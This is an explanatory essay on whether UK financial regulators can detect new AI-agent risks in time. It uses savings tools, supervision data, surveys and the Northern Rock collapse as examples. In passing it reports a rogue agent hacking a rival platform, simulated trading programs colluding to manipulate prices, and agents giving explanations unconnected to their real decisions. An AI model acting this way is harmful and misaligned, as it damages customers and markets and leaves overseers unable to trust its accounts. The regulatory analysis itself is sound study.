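# Can technology-neutral regulators detect new kinds of AI risk in time?

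## What is a technology-neutral regulator, and what counts as a new kind of AI risk?

Technology-neutral regulation applies the same rules to an activity, or to its results, whatever technology a firm uses. A bank that gives bad mortgage advice breaks the same rule whether the advice came from a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model. Much of financial regulation works this way, and so does data protection law. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, is a prominent technology-neutral regulator. Part of its work is supervision, which means continuing to check firms it has already authorised and is separate from writing rules or punishing breaches. A supervisor who monitors results relies on problems showing up in them, which is somewhat less dependable when AI systems act by themselves.

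One example is a savings tool from a British bank. In August 2026, Starling Bank's *Starling to release weekly ‘smart tools’ that supercharge money management* (2026) announced "Rainy day saver", which reviews a customer's income, direct debits and spending, works out with the customer how much they can realistically save, and then sets up transfers into a savings pot. The tool is part of an assistant the bank introduced in March, in Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026). Starling built the assistant on Google's Gemini models, and customers have to opt in. The bank expected younger or more tech-savvy people to use it most, but its deputy chief information officer, Frederic Laurent, said in TechRadar's *‘We’ve removed the biggest barrier to customer AI adoption’* that older customers and those new to the bank had embraced it most.

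Suppose such a tool slightly overestimated what people with irregular wages could spare. (This fault is invented; nobody has reported one at Starling.) A self-employed driver might agree to save £150 a month, then have a direct debit bounce because a client paid late. The FCA would see an authorised bank, a lawful product, transfers that customers agreed to and the bank carried out correctly, and perhaps, some time later, a few more complaints about bounced payments, all of which look ordinary. The FCA already has rules that could deal with the fault, so its problem would be detecting it.

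### Neutral, outcome-focused and principles-based rules

"Technology-neutral", "outcome-focused" and "principles-based" describe different features of regulation, though people often use them together and treat them as one. A technology-neutral rule applies to an activity or result regardless of the technology. Outcome-focused regulation specifies the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. Principles-based regulation is worded as broad standards, such as treating customers fairly, rather than detailed instructions.

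The twelve short standards in the FCA's *PRIN 2 The Principles* show why it helps to distinguish these ideas. For example, a firm must conduct its business with integrity, manage conflicts of interest fairly, and disclose to the FCA anything about itself that the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. All twelve are broad and none mentions a technology, but several concern conduct more than results. Principle 2 requires "due skill, care and diligence", which a firm can exercise and still leave its customers worse off.

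Principle 12, the Consumer Duty, comes closest to a pure outcome rule. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In force since July 2023, it includes three general obligations to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Further rules cover products and services, price and value, customers' understanding, and support. Some of these rules prescribe many steps even though they are technology-neutral. Under the FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, a firm that designs a product must specify its target market at a "sufficiently granular level", assess all relevant risks to that market, including those to vulnerable customers, and put the product through an approval process before selling it.

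A law can also cover a single technology but regulate results. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies only to self-driving vehicles, but its central safety standard is that they should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and engineers can decide how to achieve that. The EU's AI Act also covers one technology, but it mostly regulates process. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation using a high-risk AI system under the Act guarantees that it has monitoring in place, but does not guarantee that nobody will be harmed.

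Recital 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says that data protection should be technologically neutral and should not depend on the techniques used. Recitals explain a law's purpose and are not binding by themselves, but the GDPR's binding articles take the same approach. Article 5 requires organisations to process personal data lawfully and fairly, and to be able to demonstrate that they do. Reed and colleagues class both the GDPR and UK financial regulation as outcome-based, so in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant and "the AI did it" is no defence. They argue that in practice, official guidance and lenient treatment of isolated failures reduce this to something like a duty of due diligence.

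The Consumer Duty is also qualified, and for new risks the most important qualification is that harm must be "foreseeable". The FCA judges firms by what it could reasonably expect of a prudent firm in the same business. It does not expect them to prevent all harm; a mortgage, for example, always carries some risk of repossession. A firm that sells a product once and has no continuing relationship with the customer need not guard against harm that becomes foreseeable only later. But firms do have to respond to emerging trends that reveal new sources of harm. Causing a kind of harm that no prudent firm would have thought of may therefore not be a breach at first, and whether it ever becomes one depends partly on how soon somebody notices the harm.

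The Senior Managers Regime, which applies alongside the Duty, makes named executives personally accountable for areas of a firm. According to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the FCA on AI in retail finance, the firm sets out each manager's area in a formal statement and applies for the FCA's approval. The manager must then take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in that area. The regime is also technology-neutral, because the executive in charge of savings is responsible for transfers whether a clerk or an AI system makes them. But taking reasonable steps presumably gets harder when nobody can predict what the system will do.

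These financial rules apply inside the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not. The boundary depends on the activity, so as Mills puts it, it does not matter whether the business is a bank, an insurer, a technology firm "or even a dentist".

### What an AI agent does differently

Banks have long automated the movement of money, for example through monthly standing orders. Another of Starling Bank's tools helps small businesses save for tax by moving a percentage of chosen transactions into a separate pot. Once somebody has set the percentage, the tool follows a fixed procedure, so anyone who reads the procedure knows what will happen to next month's payments.

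An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal, chooses its own steps, and acts through tools or transactions. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which the human user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. For example, a user might want £500 by July and leave the agent to decide how to get it. The agent can also bring in other AI systems to help and change its plan as new information arrives.

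Companies use the word "agent" loosely, and Mills complains that they now apply it to old rules-based workflows. A genuine agent decides how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. Mills sorts systems by what is left for the human to do. With the least autonomous systems, the human is an operator who uses AI as a tool. As autonomy increases, the human becomes a collaborator or a consultant, then an approver who signs off what the AI has prepared, and finally an observer who sets limits beforehand and checks the results afterwards. Rainy day saver seems to belong around the approver stage, because it settles the amount with the customer before it sets up transfers. A version that adjusted the savings each week by itself would make the customer an observer.

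Because of this difference, one trial more or less settles how a standing order behaves, while a thousand trials of an agent only sample what it does in the situations the testers thought of. Reed and colleagues argue that a single breach by an agent offers little insight into whether the same service will repeat it, which makes it hard for supervisors to find patterns of failure and warn the rest of the industry. That looks too pessimistic, since individual car accidents are also unpredictable and insurers still find patterns in them. But insurers have large numbers of claims to work from, and a supervisor who reads a few files from each firm does not have that much data.

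Treating an AI agent as a very fast employee may work well enough legally, since firms have always answered for their staff, who also choose their own steps. It works less well for finding out why something happened. A manager can ask a clerk why a payment went out and usually learn something from the answer. An AI agent will also give a plausible explanation, but Reed and colleagues warn that it may have no connection with how the system reached its decision.

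### Four kinds of novelty

For a regulator, a new kind of risk is a way of causing harm that its existing categories, indicators or tests were not designed to detect. A problem that engineers have known about for years can therefore still be new to a regulator. A risk from AI can be new in four ways.

1. A familiar harm with a new cause. In October 2026 US banks were restricting AI agents' access to customer accounts, with unauthorised transactions among their worries, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026). Unauthorised payments are as old as the cheque book. What is new is a customer who willingly gives a piece of software access to the account, and then finds that it has paid for something the customer never wanted.

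2. A familiar harm at new speed or scale. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, argued the same month that the pace of technological change had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, as Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026) reported. Financial regulators have worried about all three for decades. Their measures may still work and simply come round too seldom, since a monthly return is not much use against something that is over by lunchtime.

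3. A harm that fits no existing category. Academics and consumer groups put one to Mills: people who leave their financial decisions to an AI assistant may slowly lose the ability to judge its recommendations, or to cope when the service is down. Nobody has mis-sold them anything, and they may even be richer. The Consumer Duty's rules on customers' understanding come near, but those bind each firm in its own dealings with customers, and the loss could build up over years of using several assistants. So far this is a worry more than a finding.

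4. A harm that hides from the indicators in use. Mills warns that firms with similar models could all withdraw from the same group of customers. Suppose three lenders each refuse 15 per cent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, about one applicant in 300 gets three refusals (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15). If all three use the same model on the same data, it is 15 in every hundred. Each lender reports a refusal rate of 15 per cent either way.

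A technology-neutral regulator should do best at detecting familiar harms with new causes. If it counts disputed payments whatever caused them, it can detect harm from a cause that nobody predicted. It has much less evidence when it has no category for the harm, or when the count stays the same while the harm grows. A single fault can also be new in more than one way. The invented savings fault is a new cause of a familiar harm, but if the drivers blame themselves for the bounced payments and never complain, the harm will also be missing from the complaint figures.

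### From foreseeing a risk to acting on it

When people say that a regulator "spotted" a risk, they may mean that it foresaw the risk on paper, detected it in evidence, recognised what it was, or acted on it.

Savings agents are again an example. Mills has already foreseen that if enough customers delegated their finances, agents could keep moving money in search of better deals, which could in theory change how firms price savings. Detecting this would take evidence, such as deposits leaving several banks within minutes of a small change in interest rates. Recognising that agents were the cause would take more evidence, because a marketing campaign or a rumour about one of the banks could produce similar figures. The regulator could only then choose a response that suited the cause, such as a warning to firms or limits on how often agents may move money.

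A regulator can manage some of these steps and fail at the others. It may publish a good account of a danger but never collect the figures that would reveal it. It may misclassify the evidence, for example by logging the drivers' complaints as ordinary bounced payments. Or it may understand what is happening but lack the power to respond. A general-purpose chatbot that steers people's pension choices may fall outside the regulatory perimeter, and the FCA can only recommend that the Treasury change the perimeter. Action can also come before the other steps. The US banks that restricted outside agents were responding to a concern, which can arise before there is a pattern of losses.

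The detection delay is the time from the first occurrence of a failure to the regulator's recognition of it as a pattern. It covers detecting and recognising, but not the time needed to act. A regulator detects a risk in time if it can still act before the harm becomes serious or irreversible, so that

detection delay + time needed to act < time until serious or irreversible harm.

How quickly a regulator must act depends on how soon the harm becomes hard to reverse, so no fixed number of days applies. A bank can refund the charge for a bounced direct debit months later and leave most customers no worse off, but a refund that late would not undo the harm to a family that had already lost its home over missed mortgage payments. Silicon Valley Bank in California failed in March 2023 within two days of announcing a loss, as depositors rushed to withdraw their money. A supervisor who needed a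 week to recognise that pattern would have been too late. AI agents may also delay detection, because customers have no reason to complain until they notice a loss. Mills warns that when a system makes thousands of small decisions on a customer's behalf, the customer may lose out before being aware of it.

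## How does an outcome-focused regulator find out that something is going wrong?

The FCA regulates around 50,000 firms, far too many to watch closely. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Geale, an FCA executive director, told MPs that it therefore expects a firm to know what result a product should produce, test whether customers get that result, and keep the evidence. Supervisors can then look at the design, the results and the firm's controls. Geale did not expect supervisors to examine the AI model as well, because they are not coders, and he doubted that they would "be able to spot a rogue piece of data". They would look for unexpected results or trends, and would want the firm to correct these and then trace the cause.

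So somebody has to notice a bad result, and the news has to reach the FCA.

### Firms and their staff

The firm itself ought to be the quickest source. If a bank found that its savings tool was overestimating how much drivers could save, it could tell the FCA within days which customers had lost money and how much. No other source offers that much detail so early. But the bank first has to discover the fault and decide that it is serious enough to report.

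A firm may also depend on a supplier for the facts. The FCA's outsourcing rules require firms to make sure that suppliers disclose any development that could materially affect the service. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making contractual promises about agents, because nobody can predict what the agents will do. Even when a firm has the facts, its written reports can be poor. Reed and colleagues cite a review by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, of the first year of risk assessments under online safety law, which found that many platforms had left out important information about governance and had not made clear who was responsible for the assessment.

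Employees can go to the regulator when a firm knows about a problem and keeps quiet. A whistleblower can show what managers knew and when, which the regulator can't learn from statistics. The warning often comes late, since most people try their own managers first and worry about their careers. Whistleblowing also depends on someone knowing about the problem. When a sales team misleads customers, dozens of people may be aware of it and one of them may eventually report it, but an AI agent can mislead customers without any employee planning or noticing it.

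### Complaints and transaction records

Geale told the Treasury Committee that the FCA looks at customer complaints, cases that reach the Financial Ombudsman Service, and trends in the products firms sell. His colleague Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said it also draws on social media and its own contact centre.

Complaints are useful because customers can make them without knowing what caused the problem. The driver with the bounced direct debit can complain without knowing that an AI system chose the £150. But he will only do so if he thinks it is worth an evening of his time. Complaints are especially poor at revealing omissions, such as a loan offer that a customer should have received but didn't.

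Complaints are also slow to reach the regulator. A firm usually has eight weeks to answer before the customer can go to the ombudsman, and firms send the FCA their complaint figures twice a year. A complaint from January may therefore not appear in the figures until the summer. Social media is much faster, but it is hard to tell one angry customer with many followers from a real pattern.

Transaction data reaches the regulator even if nobody has noticed a problem. Investment firms report their trades to the FCA by the end of the next working day, and mortgage lenders send data on individual loans every quarter. The FCA has no comparable daily feed of ordinary bank transfers, so the savings fault would not show up in the data it receives. Where data exists, it records what happened but not why. An analyst also has to decide what to search for, which is hard when the type of harm is new.

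### Visits and reviews

Supervisors who visit a firm can find things that no customer could complain about, such as an approval committee that has never turned anything down. In a thematic review, the regulator examines one topic across a sample of firms, so it can also see which of them are unusual.

Supervisors, though, mostly inspect the firm's system of control. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank of England, told the Treasury Committee that supervisors cannot check every position in a trading book but can check the framework around it. The Bank was still working out how to apply that approach to AI. Supervisors who inspect a bank this way can confirm that it monitors its savings tool, but they are less likely to discover that it is monitoring the wrong thing.

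The largest institutions have frequent contact with their supervisors, while a small firm may go years without a visit. Supervisors are paying more attention to AI. The Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, planned to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

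The FCA also invites firms to test AI products under its supervision. Its "supercharged sandbox" gives them artificial data and computing tools, and its AI Live Testing scheme is for products closer to use. Firms in these schemes get more scrutiny than they would in everyday supervision. Rusu said that by October 2025 more than 132 firms had applied to the sandbox and about 50 to AI Live Testing. The FCA accepts roughly 30 per cent of applicants, which suggests 50 or 60 firms across both schemes. It chooses them partly for their likely benefit to the market, so they are probably not the firms most likely to cause trouble.

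A year later, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice from these schemes, from supervision and from talks with the industry. That pace is reasonable for guidance but slow for a warning to other firms.

At the 2025 hearing, Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management of AI was inadequate. The FCA had previously taken action against a high-cost lender that did not understand its own algorithm and was producing poor results, so the method can catch this kind of failure. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the lack of AI cases meant that firms were being careful or that the FCA had missed something. Geale thought firms were being cautious because the Senior Managers Regime makes somebody answerable.

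### Surveys of AI use

A survey can reveal what firms are doing before anything has gone wrong. The Bank of England and the FCA have run four on AI, in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The third is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and the fourth is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the fourth survey's main results.

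| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 (105 to the full survey) |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that came from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of the systems firms rated highly material | 35% | 53% |

The regulators warned against comparing the years directly, because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed.

Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey in 2026, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions by staff. At 46 per cent of firms, agents could carry out actions within predefined rules, and at 22 per cent they needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9 per cent were using agents, or planned to use them in the following year, for trades,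 payments or decisions about customers. In the 2024 survey, 2 per cent of the AI uses that firms reported were fully autonomous, but this is a share of uses rather than firms, so it cannot be compared directly with the 2026 figure.

This is fairly reassuring about how much harm autonomous agents could be doing now, but the answers about how well firms understand their AI are less reassuring. In 2024, 34 per cent of firms claimed a complete understanding of the AI they used and 46 per cent only a partial one, largely because they had bought models from others. In 2026, 24 per cent said they knew their third-party systems in depth and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to a Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The questions differed between the two years, so understanding may not have declined. But a supervisor who asks one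 of these firms how a bought-in system works will often be told what the supplier told the firm.

Firms also seem better at writing policies than at checking systems. In the 2026 survey, 94 per cent had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and the same was true of periodic reviews and of tests for leaks.

Taking part in the Bank and FCA survey was voluntary, and results can depend heavily on which firms respond. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another official survey, from early 2025, in which 21 per cent of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, compared with 75 per cent in the Bank and FCA survey a few months earlier. The government survey covered a wider sector, and larger firms across the economy were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI. The Bank and FCA surveys probably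 describe big, engaged firms quite well but are a poor guide to a three-person mortgage broker.

*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that firms had until 31 July to respond, so the results were about three months old when they came out. The delay between surveys is longer. Officials at the October 2025 hearing were still quoting answers from 2024. A survey of adoption can show where harm might occur, but it cannot show that any has occurred.

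### Journalists and researchers

Outsiders such as reporters and researchers can help find harms that forms have no category for, because they choose their own questions. A reporter can put the same question to ten banks' chatbots. A researcher can invent a hundred customers who differ only in how regular their wages are, and compare what a savings tool recommends for each. Both can ask why the answers differ without the firm's permission.

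Researchers can even spot a risk before the technology is widely used. A simulation at the Wharton business school, described by 凤凰网, suggested that trading programs could drift into manipulating prices without communicating, at a time when few firms let AI trade by itself. But a simulation only shows that something can happen, and a regulator cannot fine anyone based on one. Journalists usually need a victim, a leak or a spectacular failure, so they would be unlikely to report a small overestimate in a savings tool. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 story in The Times about a rogue agent that hacked a rival platform, as an example of agent behaviour that would be criminal in a human.

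### How many harms come before a pattern?

A regulator usually needs several reports before it recognises a pattern. Suppose that N firms use similar agents, and that each firm suffers L occurrences of a fault per year. People recognise and report a share p of these, and the regulator sees a pattern once it has k reports. Reports arrive at a rate of LNp per year, so on average

wait = k / (LNp) years

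occurrences by then = k / p.

In an invented example, 200 firms each have one occurrence every two years (L = 0.5), 2 per cent of occurrences are reported, and the regulator needs five reports to see a pattern. The firms have 100 occurrences a year, and the regulator hears about two of them. It waits two and a half years for the fifth report, and by then there have been about 250 occurrences. If occurrences happen at random, the wait could easily be a year shorter or longer.

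If 2,000 firms adopt the agent, the wait falls to three months, but the number of occurrences by then is still 250, because N does not appear in the second formula. If the regulator takes six months to act after recognising the pattern, another 50 occurrences happen in the first case and 500 in the second. Fast adoption therefore shortens the detection delay but can still leave more people harmed.

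To reduce the number of harms before detection, the regulator has to raise p or lower k. If people reported 20 per cent of occurrences, it would recognise the pattern after about 25. Treating two reports as a pattern would cut the figure to 100, but a regulator with 50,000 firms constantly receives pairs of similar reports and would investigate many coincidences.

Concealment lowers p. If the reporting share falls from 2 per cent to half a per cent, the wait in the original example rises to ten years and the number of occurrences to 1,000. A log that wrongly records a task as completed would have the same effect, even if the agent had no bad intentions.

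The formulas treat occurrences as separate events spread over time, but some failures affect many firms simultaneously. If all 200 firms rely on one model and the supplier releases a faulty update, there may be no early cases to report before the disaster itself. 凤凰网 raises the possibility that a supplier's error could hit many institutions at once, or make their trading systems miscalculate risk together. In the 2026 survey, three suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Near misses might give some warning if firms recognise and report them.

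### If firms cannot foresee, decide or explain

In the arithmetic, agents make detection harder by changing a few numbers. Reed and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental, because current regulation rests on three assumptions and agents undermine all of them.

The first is that firms can assess and guard against the risks they create, including risks from technology they buy. With AI, the knowledge this requires is split between the developer, which knows the model's weaknesses, and the firm that buys it, such as a bank, which knows how the model will be used. Some risks come from the combination of a model's weaknesses and a particular use, so nobody knows about them until the system is running.

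The second assumption is that people make the decisions and carry them out. This has allowed regulators to do without precise performance standards, because an experienced person can recognise competent work by another person. Supervisors do not have the same intuitive sense of what a competent AI agent would have done. As a stopgap, Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to perform at least as well as a human would.

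The third is that a firm can give reasons for its decisions and explain its failures. If the only explanation is a plausible story from the agent, the supervisor cannot judge whether the firm's fix will stop the fault from recurring.

Oversight today mostly happens after the event and relies on information and analysis from the firm. Reed and colleagues conclude that this approach will become ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, and may become a formality in which the right documents are on file but nobody is in control. They propose that supervisors monitor AI systems while the systems are running.

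Reed and colleagues add that firms may have reasons not to look for problems. Close monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a problem, which obliges it to act and can count against it under several laws. For example, bias that a bank finds through monitoring for the FCA could also expose it to liability under the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. A firm that monitors very little can plead ignorance. They write that firms "will naturally prefer ignorance" when knowledge comes too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish responsibility.

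The incentive is real, but I don't expect it to decide every case, and the law works against it. The Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor the results their customers get, and Geale told the Treasury Committee that "I did not understand it" is no defence. The UK's data protection regulator says it takes self-reporting into account when deciding penalties. Still, these pressures work only on firms that expect somebody to find out, and in the example above the regulator hears about one occurrence in fifty. In the survey, only around half of firms report ongoing monitoring. The others may prefer not to know, but the finding is equally consistent with firms having bought the technology last year and not yet worked out how to monitor it.

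Microsoft funded the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, which produced the paper. The paper discloses this and says that its authors alone are responsible for their views. Microsoft sells AI and cloud services to regulated firms, so it has a stake in who is held responsible for failures. The paper's main proposal, to extend regulation to suppliers, would add to Microsoft's obligations. A second suggestion is more favourable to Microsoft. Regulation might have the big AI providers analyse system-wide risks instead of the regulator, since they may be the only ones with the necessary expertise. The paper makes a legal argument that readers can check for themselves, and it includes no measurements of how quickly regulators detect problems.

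How much of this argument holds depends on where the regulator gets its information. Firms' own reports, supervisory visits and surveys are much less useful if firms do not understand their systems. Whistleblowing is less useful if no human took part in the decision. But complaints do not rely on any of the three assumptions. The driver can complain once he notices that a payment bounced, even if he did not foresee the fault and cannot explain it. Transaction records and tests by outsiders also work whether or not the firm can explain its agent's behaviour.

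"Ineffective" is therefore too strong a word for detection, at least for harms that somebody can feel or count. The criticism is more convincing about what happens after detection. A bank can refund the drivers without knowing why its tool failed them, but it cannot trace the cause, as Geale would expect, if there is no reliable account of what the system did. The regulator might then recognise a pattern of losses but be unable to tell other firms how to avoid it.

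The argument is stronger still for harms that customers cannot see, because the regulator has to rely on what firms know. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) sets out how its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, plans to monitor AI. It will combine the AI survey, a consortium of outside experts, and intelligence from markets and supervisors. Using several sources is sensible, since one may include what another misses. But much of this information starts with the firms, and if they have all misunderstood the same supplier's model, the same mistake may well appear in both the survey and the supervisors' intelligence.

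## Did principles-based supervision notice the risks behind the 2007–08 financial crisis?

Until 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) did the FCA's present job and also checked that banks were financially sound. It called itself a principles-based regulator, and eleven of the FCA's twelve principles come from the FSA's rulebook. In September 2007 Northern Rock, a bank the FSA supervised, suffered the first run on a British high-street bank since Victorian times. The FSA had already published a warning about the kind of risk that brought the bank down, but it did not act on that risk at Northern Rock until the bank's funding had stopped.

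Adair Turner, the FSA's new chairman, wrote *The Turner Review* (2009) at the Chancellor's request. It says the FSA had believed that markets mostly corrected themselves and that a bank's managers could judge its business better than any official could. Supervisors therefore checked that a bank had suitable committees, reporting lines and procedures, and seldom challenged its strategy. When a bank proposed someone to run its risk management, the FSA focused more on whether the candidate had been dishonest in the past than on whether they had the skills for the job.

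### Securitisation and short-term funding

A traditional mortgage lender lends savers' deposits to home buyers, who repay over 25 years. Securitisation lets the lender raise cash for new loans straight away by bundling thousands of mortgages and selling bonds that pay out as the borrowers repay. By 2007 this method funded about 18 per cent of British mortgage lending.

Other banks bought many of the bonds, which were meant to move risk out of the banking system to long-term investors such as pension funds. Some banks kept them among their trading assets, for which the rules required very little capital, and some put them in separate companies that did not appear in the usual measures of bank debt. Most of the losses fell on banks and firms that behaved like banks. A supervisor looking at one bank at a time would have found this hard to see, because the seller had got rid of a risk and the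 buyer held a highly rated bond that was supposedly easy to sell. Only someone who added up the positions of many firms could have found that the risk was still in the banking system.

Value at risk, the standard measure of trading risk, made matters worse. It estimates how much a bank might lose on a bad day from price movements over a past period, often a single year, so the estimate is low after a calm year. From about 2003, many large banks' assets grew much faster than their capital, but the risk-adjusted figures showed no such rise. The Turner Review points out that danger to the whole system may be greatest when measured risk is lowest, because a low reading encourages every bank to take larger positions.

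Short-term wholesale funding means borrowing large sums from other financial institutions instead of from savers, often for a few weeks or months. The bank has to keep replacing the loans as they fall due. Bankers thought this was safe because they could always sell some assets if lenders became nervous. That worked for a single bank in normal conditions, but it stopped working in mid-2007, when many banks tried to sell at once. A bank's ability to raise £5 billion the next month depended on what its competitors were doing, which the regulator could not learn from that bank's own reports.

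The FSA had a test for cash shortages, dating from 1996, which checked whether a bank held enough easily sold assets to survive the first week of a crisis. The test suited a brief shock like the one after the attacks of September 2001, but it was little use for judging whether a bank could survive a lasting market closure like the one that began in August 2007.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a building society, owned by its savers and borrowers, until it became a bank in October 1997. By the end of 2006 its assets had grown from £15.8 billion to £101 billion. It still lent mainly to people buying homes, and its arrears were less than half the industry average. But retail savings had fallen from 63 per cent of its funding to 22 per cent. Securitisation now supplied 40 per cent and other wholesale borrowing 24 per cent, and about half of the wholesale borrowing was due within a year.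 The bank's published annual accounts showed both the growth and the shift in funding.

About eighteen months before the run on Northern Rock, an FSA panel decided that the bank merited the lightest supervisory regime and extended the time between its major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The bank was growing by roughly 20 per cent a year, and at that rate it would have been 73 per cent larger by the next review.

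In April 2007 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* identified banks' growing use of wholesale funding as a potential risk if markets dried up. The FSA expressed similar views in its *Risk Outlook*. Northern Rock's chairman later said that these warnings had influenced the board. The bank made modest efforts to find other sources of funding, but it also increased its lending by more than 12 per cent in the first half of 2007.

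Meanwhile the official indicators were improving. On 29 June the FSA allowed Northern Rock to calculate its capital needs with its own models under Basel II, the new international standard. In that calculation, a mortgage now counted at 15 per cent of its value instead of 50. The bank had to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of the counted amount, so the minimum for a £100,000 mortgage fell from £4,000 to £1,200. In late July the bank announced a 30 per cent increase in its interim dividend.

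In July the FSA told Northern Rock that it was unhappy with the bank's stress tests, which estimate what would happen in bad conditions, and asked for more tests of a cash shortage. The chief executive, Adam Applegarth, understood the request to be mainly about bad loans, for example after a 40 per cent fall in house prices. Fifteen of the twenty scenarios the board had approved involved a cash shortage, but none involved all the bank's funding markets closing at once. Countrywide, an American mortgage lender, had paid other banks for the right to borrow in an emergency, and drew $11.5 billion that August. Applegarth said that Northern Rock had needed less of this insurance because its funding was more diversified. But its funding sources all failed for the same reason, so diversification gave it little protection.

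The markets froze on 9 August 2007. The next day the FSA contacted the firms it thought were in danger, and three days later Northern Rock confirmed that it would be in trouble if the freeze lasted. It needed to sell £5 billion of mortgage bonds in mid-September. For a month the bank and the authorities hoped that the markets would reopen or that a larger bank would buy it. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and queues formed outside its branches the next morning. Customers withdrew £4.6 billion over a few days, according to Bdaily (2009). The run stopped only after the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, guaranteed the bank's deposits. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

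| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Start of the practice: Northern Rock's first securitisation | 1999 |
| First public warning: the Bank of England on wholesale funding | April 2007 at the latest |
| Regulator's recognition: the FSA contacts firms at risk and Northern Rock replies | 10–13 August 2007 |
| Serious harm: the run begins | 14 September 2007 |
| Rule change: new law on failing banks, then a body to watch the whole system | 2009 and 2013 |

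The eight years between the first and third dates overstate the detection delay, since a small securitisation programme in 1999 did no harm. The FSA detected the problem about a day after the markets froze, but it then had only five weeks to respond, and a bank that can't borrow has few good options. To act in time, the FSA would have had to recognise the weakness while the bank could still lend less or pay for backup funding.

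The authorities were also slow to fix weaknesses they knew about. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, says in *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had found gaps in their ability to handle a failing bank in 2004. They did some work on these gaps but did not treat them as a priority. The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* (2008) adds that officials had no plan ready for announcing the guarantee that eventually stopped the run.

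### Was supervision too thin?

The FSA's internal auditors found that the team supervising Northern Rock had not rigorously pursued the threat that changing markets posed to the bank's business model, according to 4NI's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008). Their March 2008 report covered supervision from January 2005 to August 2007. Too few people worked on the case, and their managers did not check the quality of the work. The team also did not record key meetings, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*, a news report of the same findings.

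In *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, the law professor Black (2010) points out that the FSA's monitoring of Northern Rock was "remote and ad hoc". It was meant to be "close and continuous", so that the FSA would notice new risks between reviews. The rest of the organisation assumed that somebody was watching the bank, which left the FSA worse off than if it had known that it wasn't watching closely.

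This explanation is persuasive for Northern Rock, because noticing the bank's weakness required no advanced theory. Darling later said that the FSA should have asked the bank what its fallback was, and insisted on one when it had none. Still, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reported that the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said it was "impossible to judge" whether proper supervision would have changed the outcome. An attentive supervisor in 2006 would have had to tell a profitable bank with hardly any bad loans to accept lower profits.

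Thin supervision explains the wider crisis much less well. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency kept more than 30 examiners on site at a bank of Citibank's size, and American examiners read individual loan files. Even after its reforms, the FSA planned only 10 to 20 staff for a major bank, none of them permanently on site. The Turner Review, which the FSA published, found that the American system had been no better at preventing failures, while Canada, with a style closer to Britain's and far fewer supervisors per bank, had suffered less. Spain supervised intensively and also looked like a success in March 2009, but many of its savings banks needed a European rescue three years later. Four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and the FSA had an interest in finding that more inspectors would not have helped. But the comparison gives little reason to think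 that more supervisors alone would have been enough to prevent the failures.

### Were the principles to blame?

Principles-based supervision leaves the details to firms, and before the 2007–08 crisis firms got them badly wrong. That failure does not by itself show that strict rules would have done better.

Ford (2010), in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, replies that the United States, the standard example of a rule-based system, fared no better than Britain. Firms sold many of the worst products privately, outside the main securities rules, and designed some of them partly to avoid regulation. Precise rules make such avoidance easier because firms can see exactly what the rules don't cover. But the American record is an imperfect test of rule-based regulation, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities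 markets, also trusted managers at the leading investment banks. In 2004 it let those banks set their capital reserves using their own risk models, with little scrutiny.

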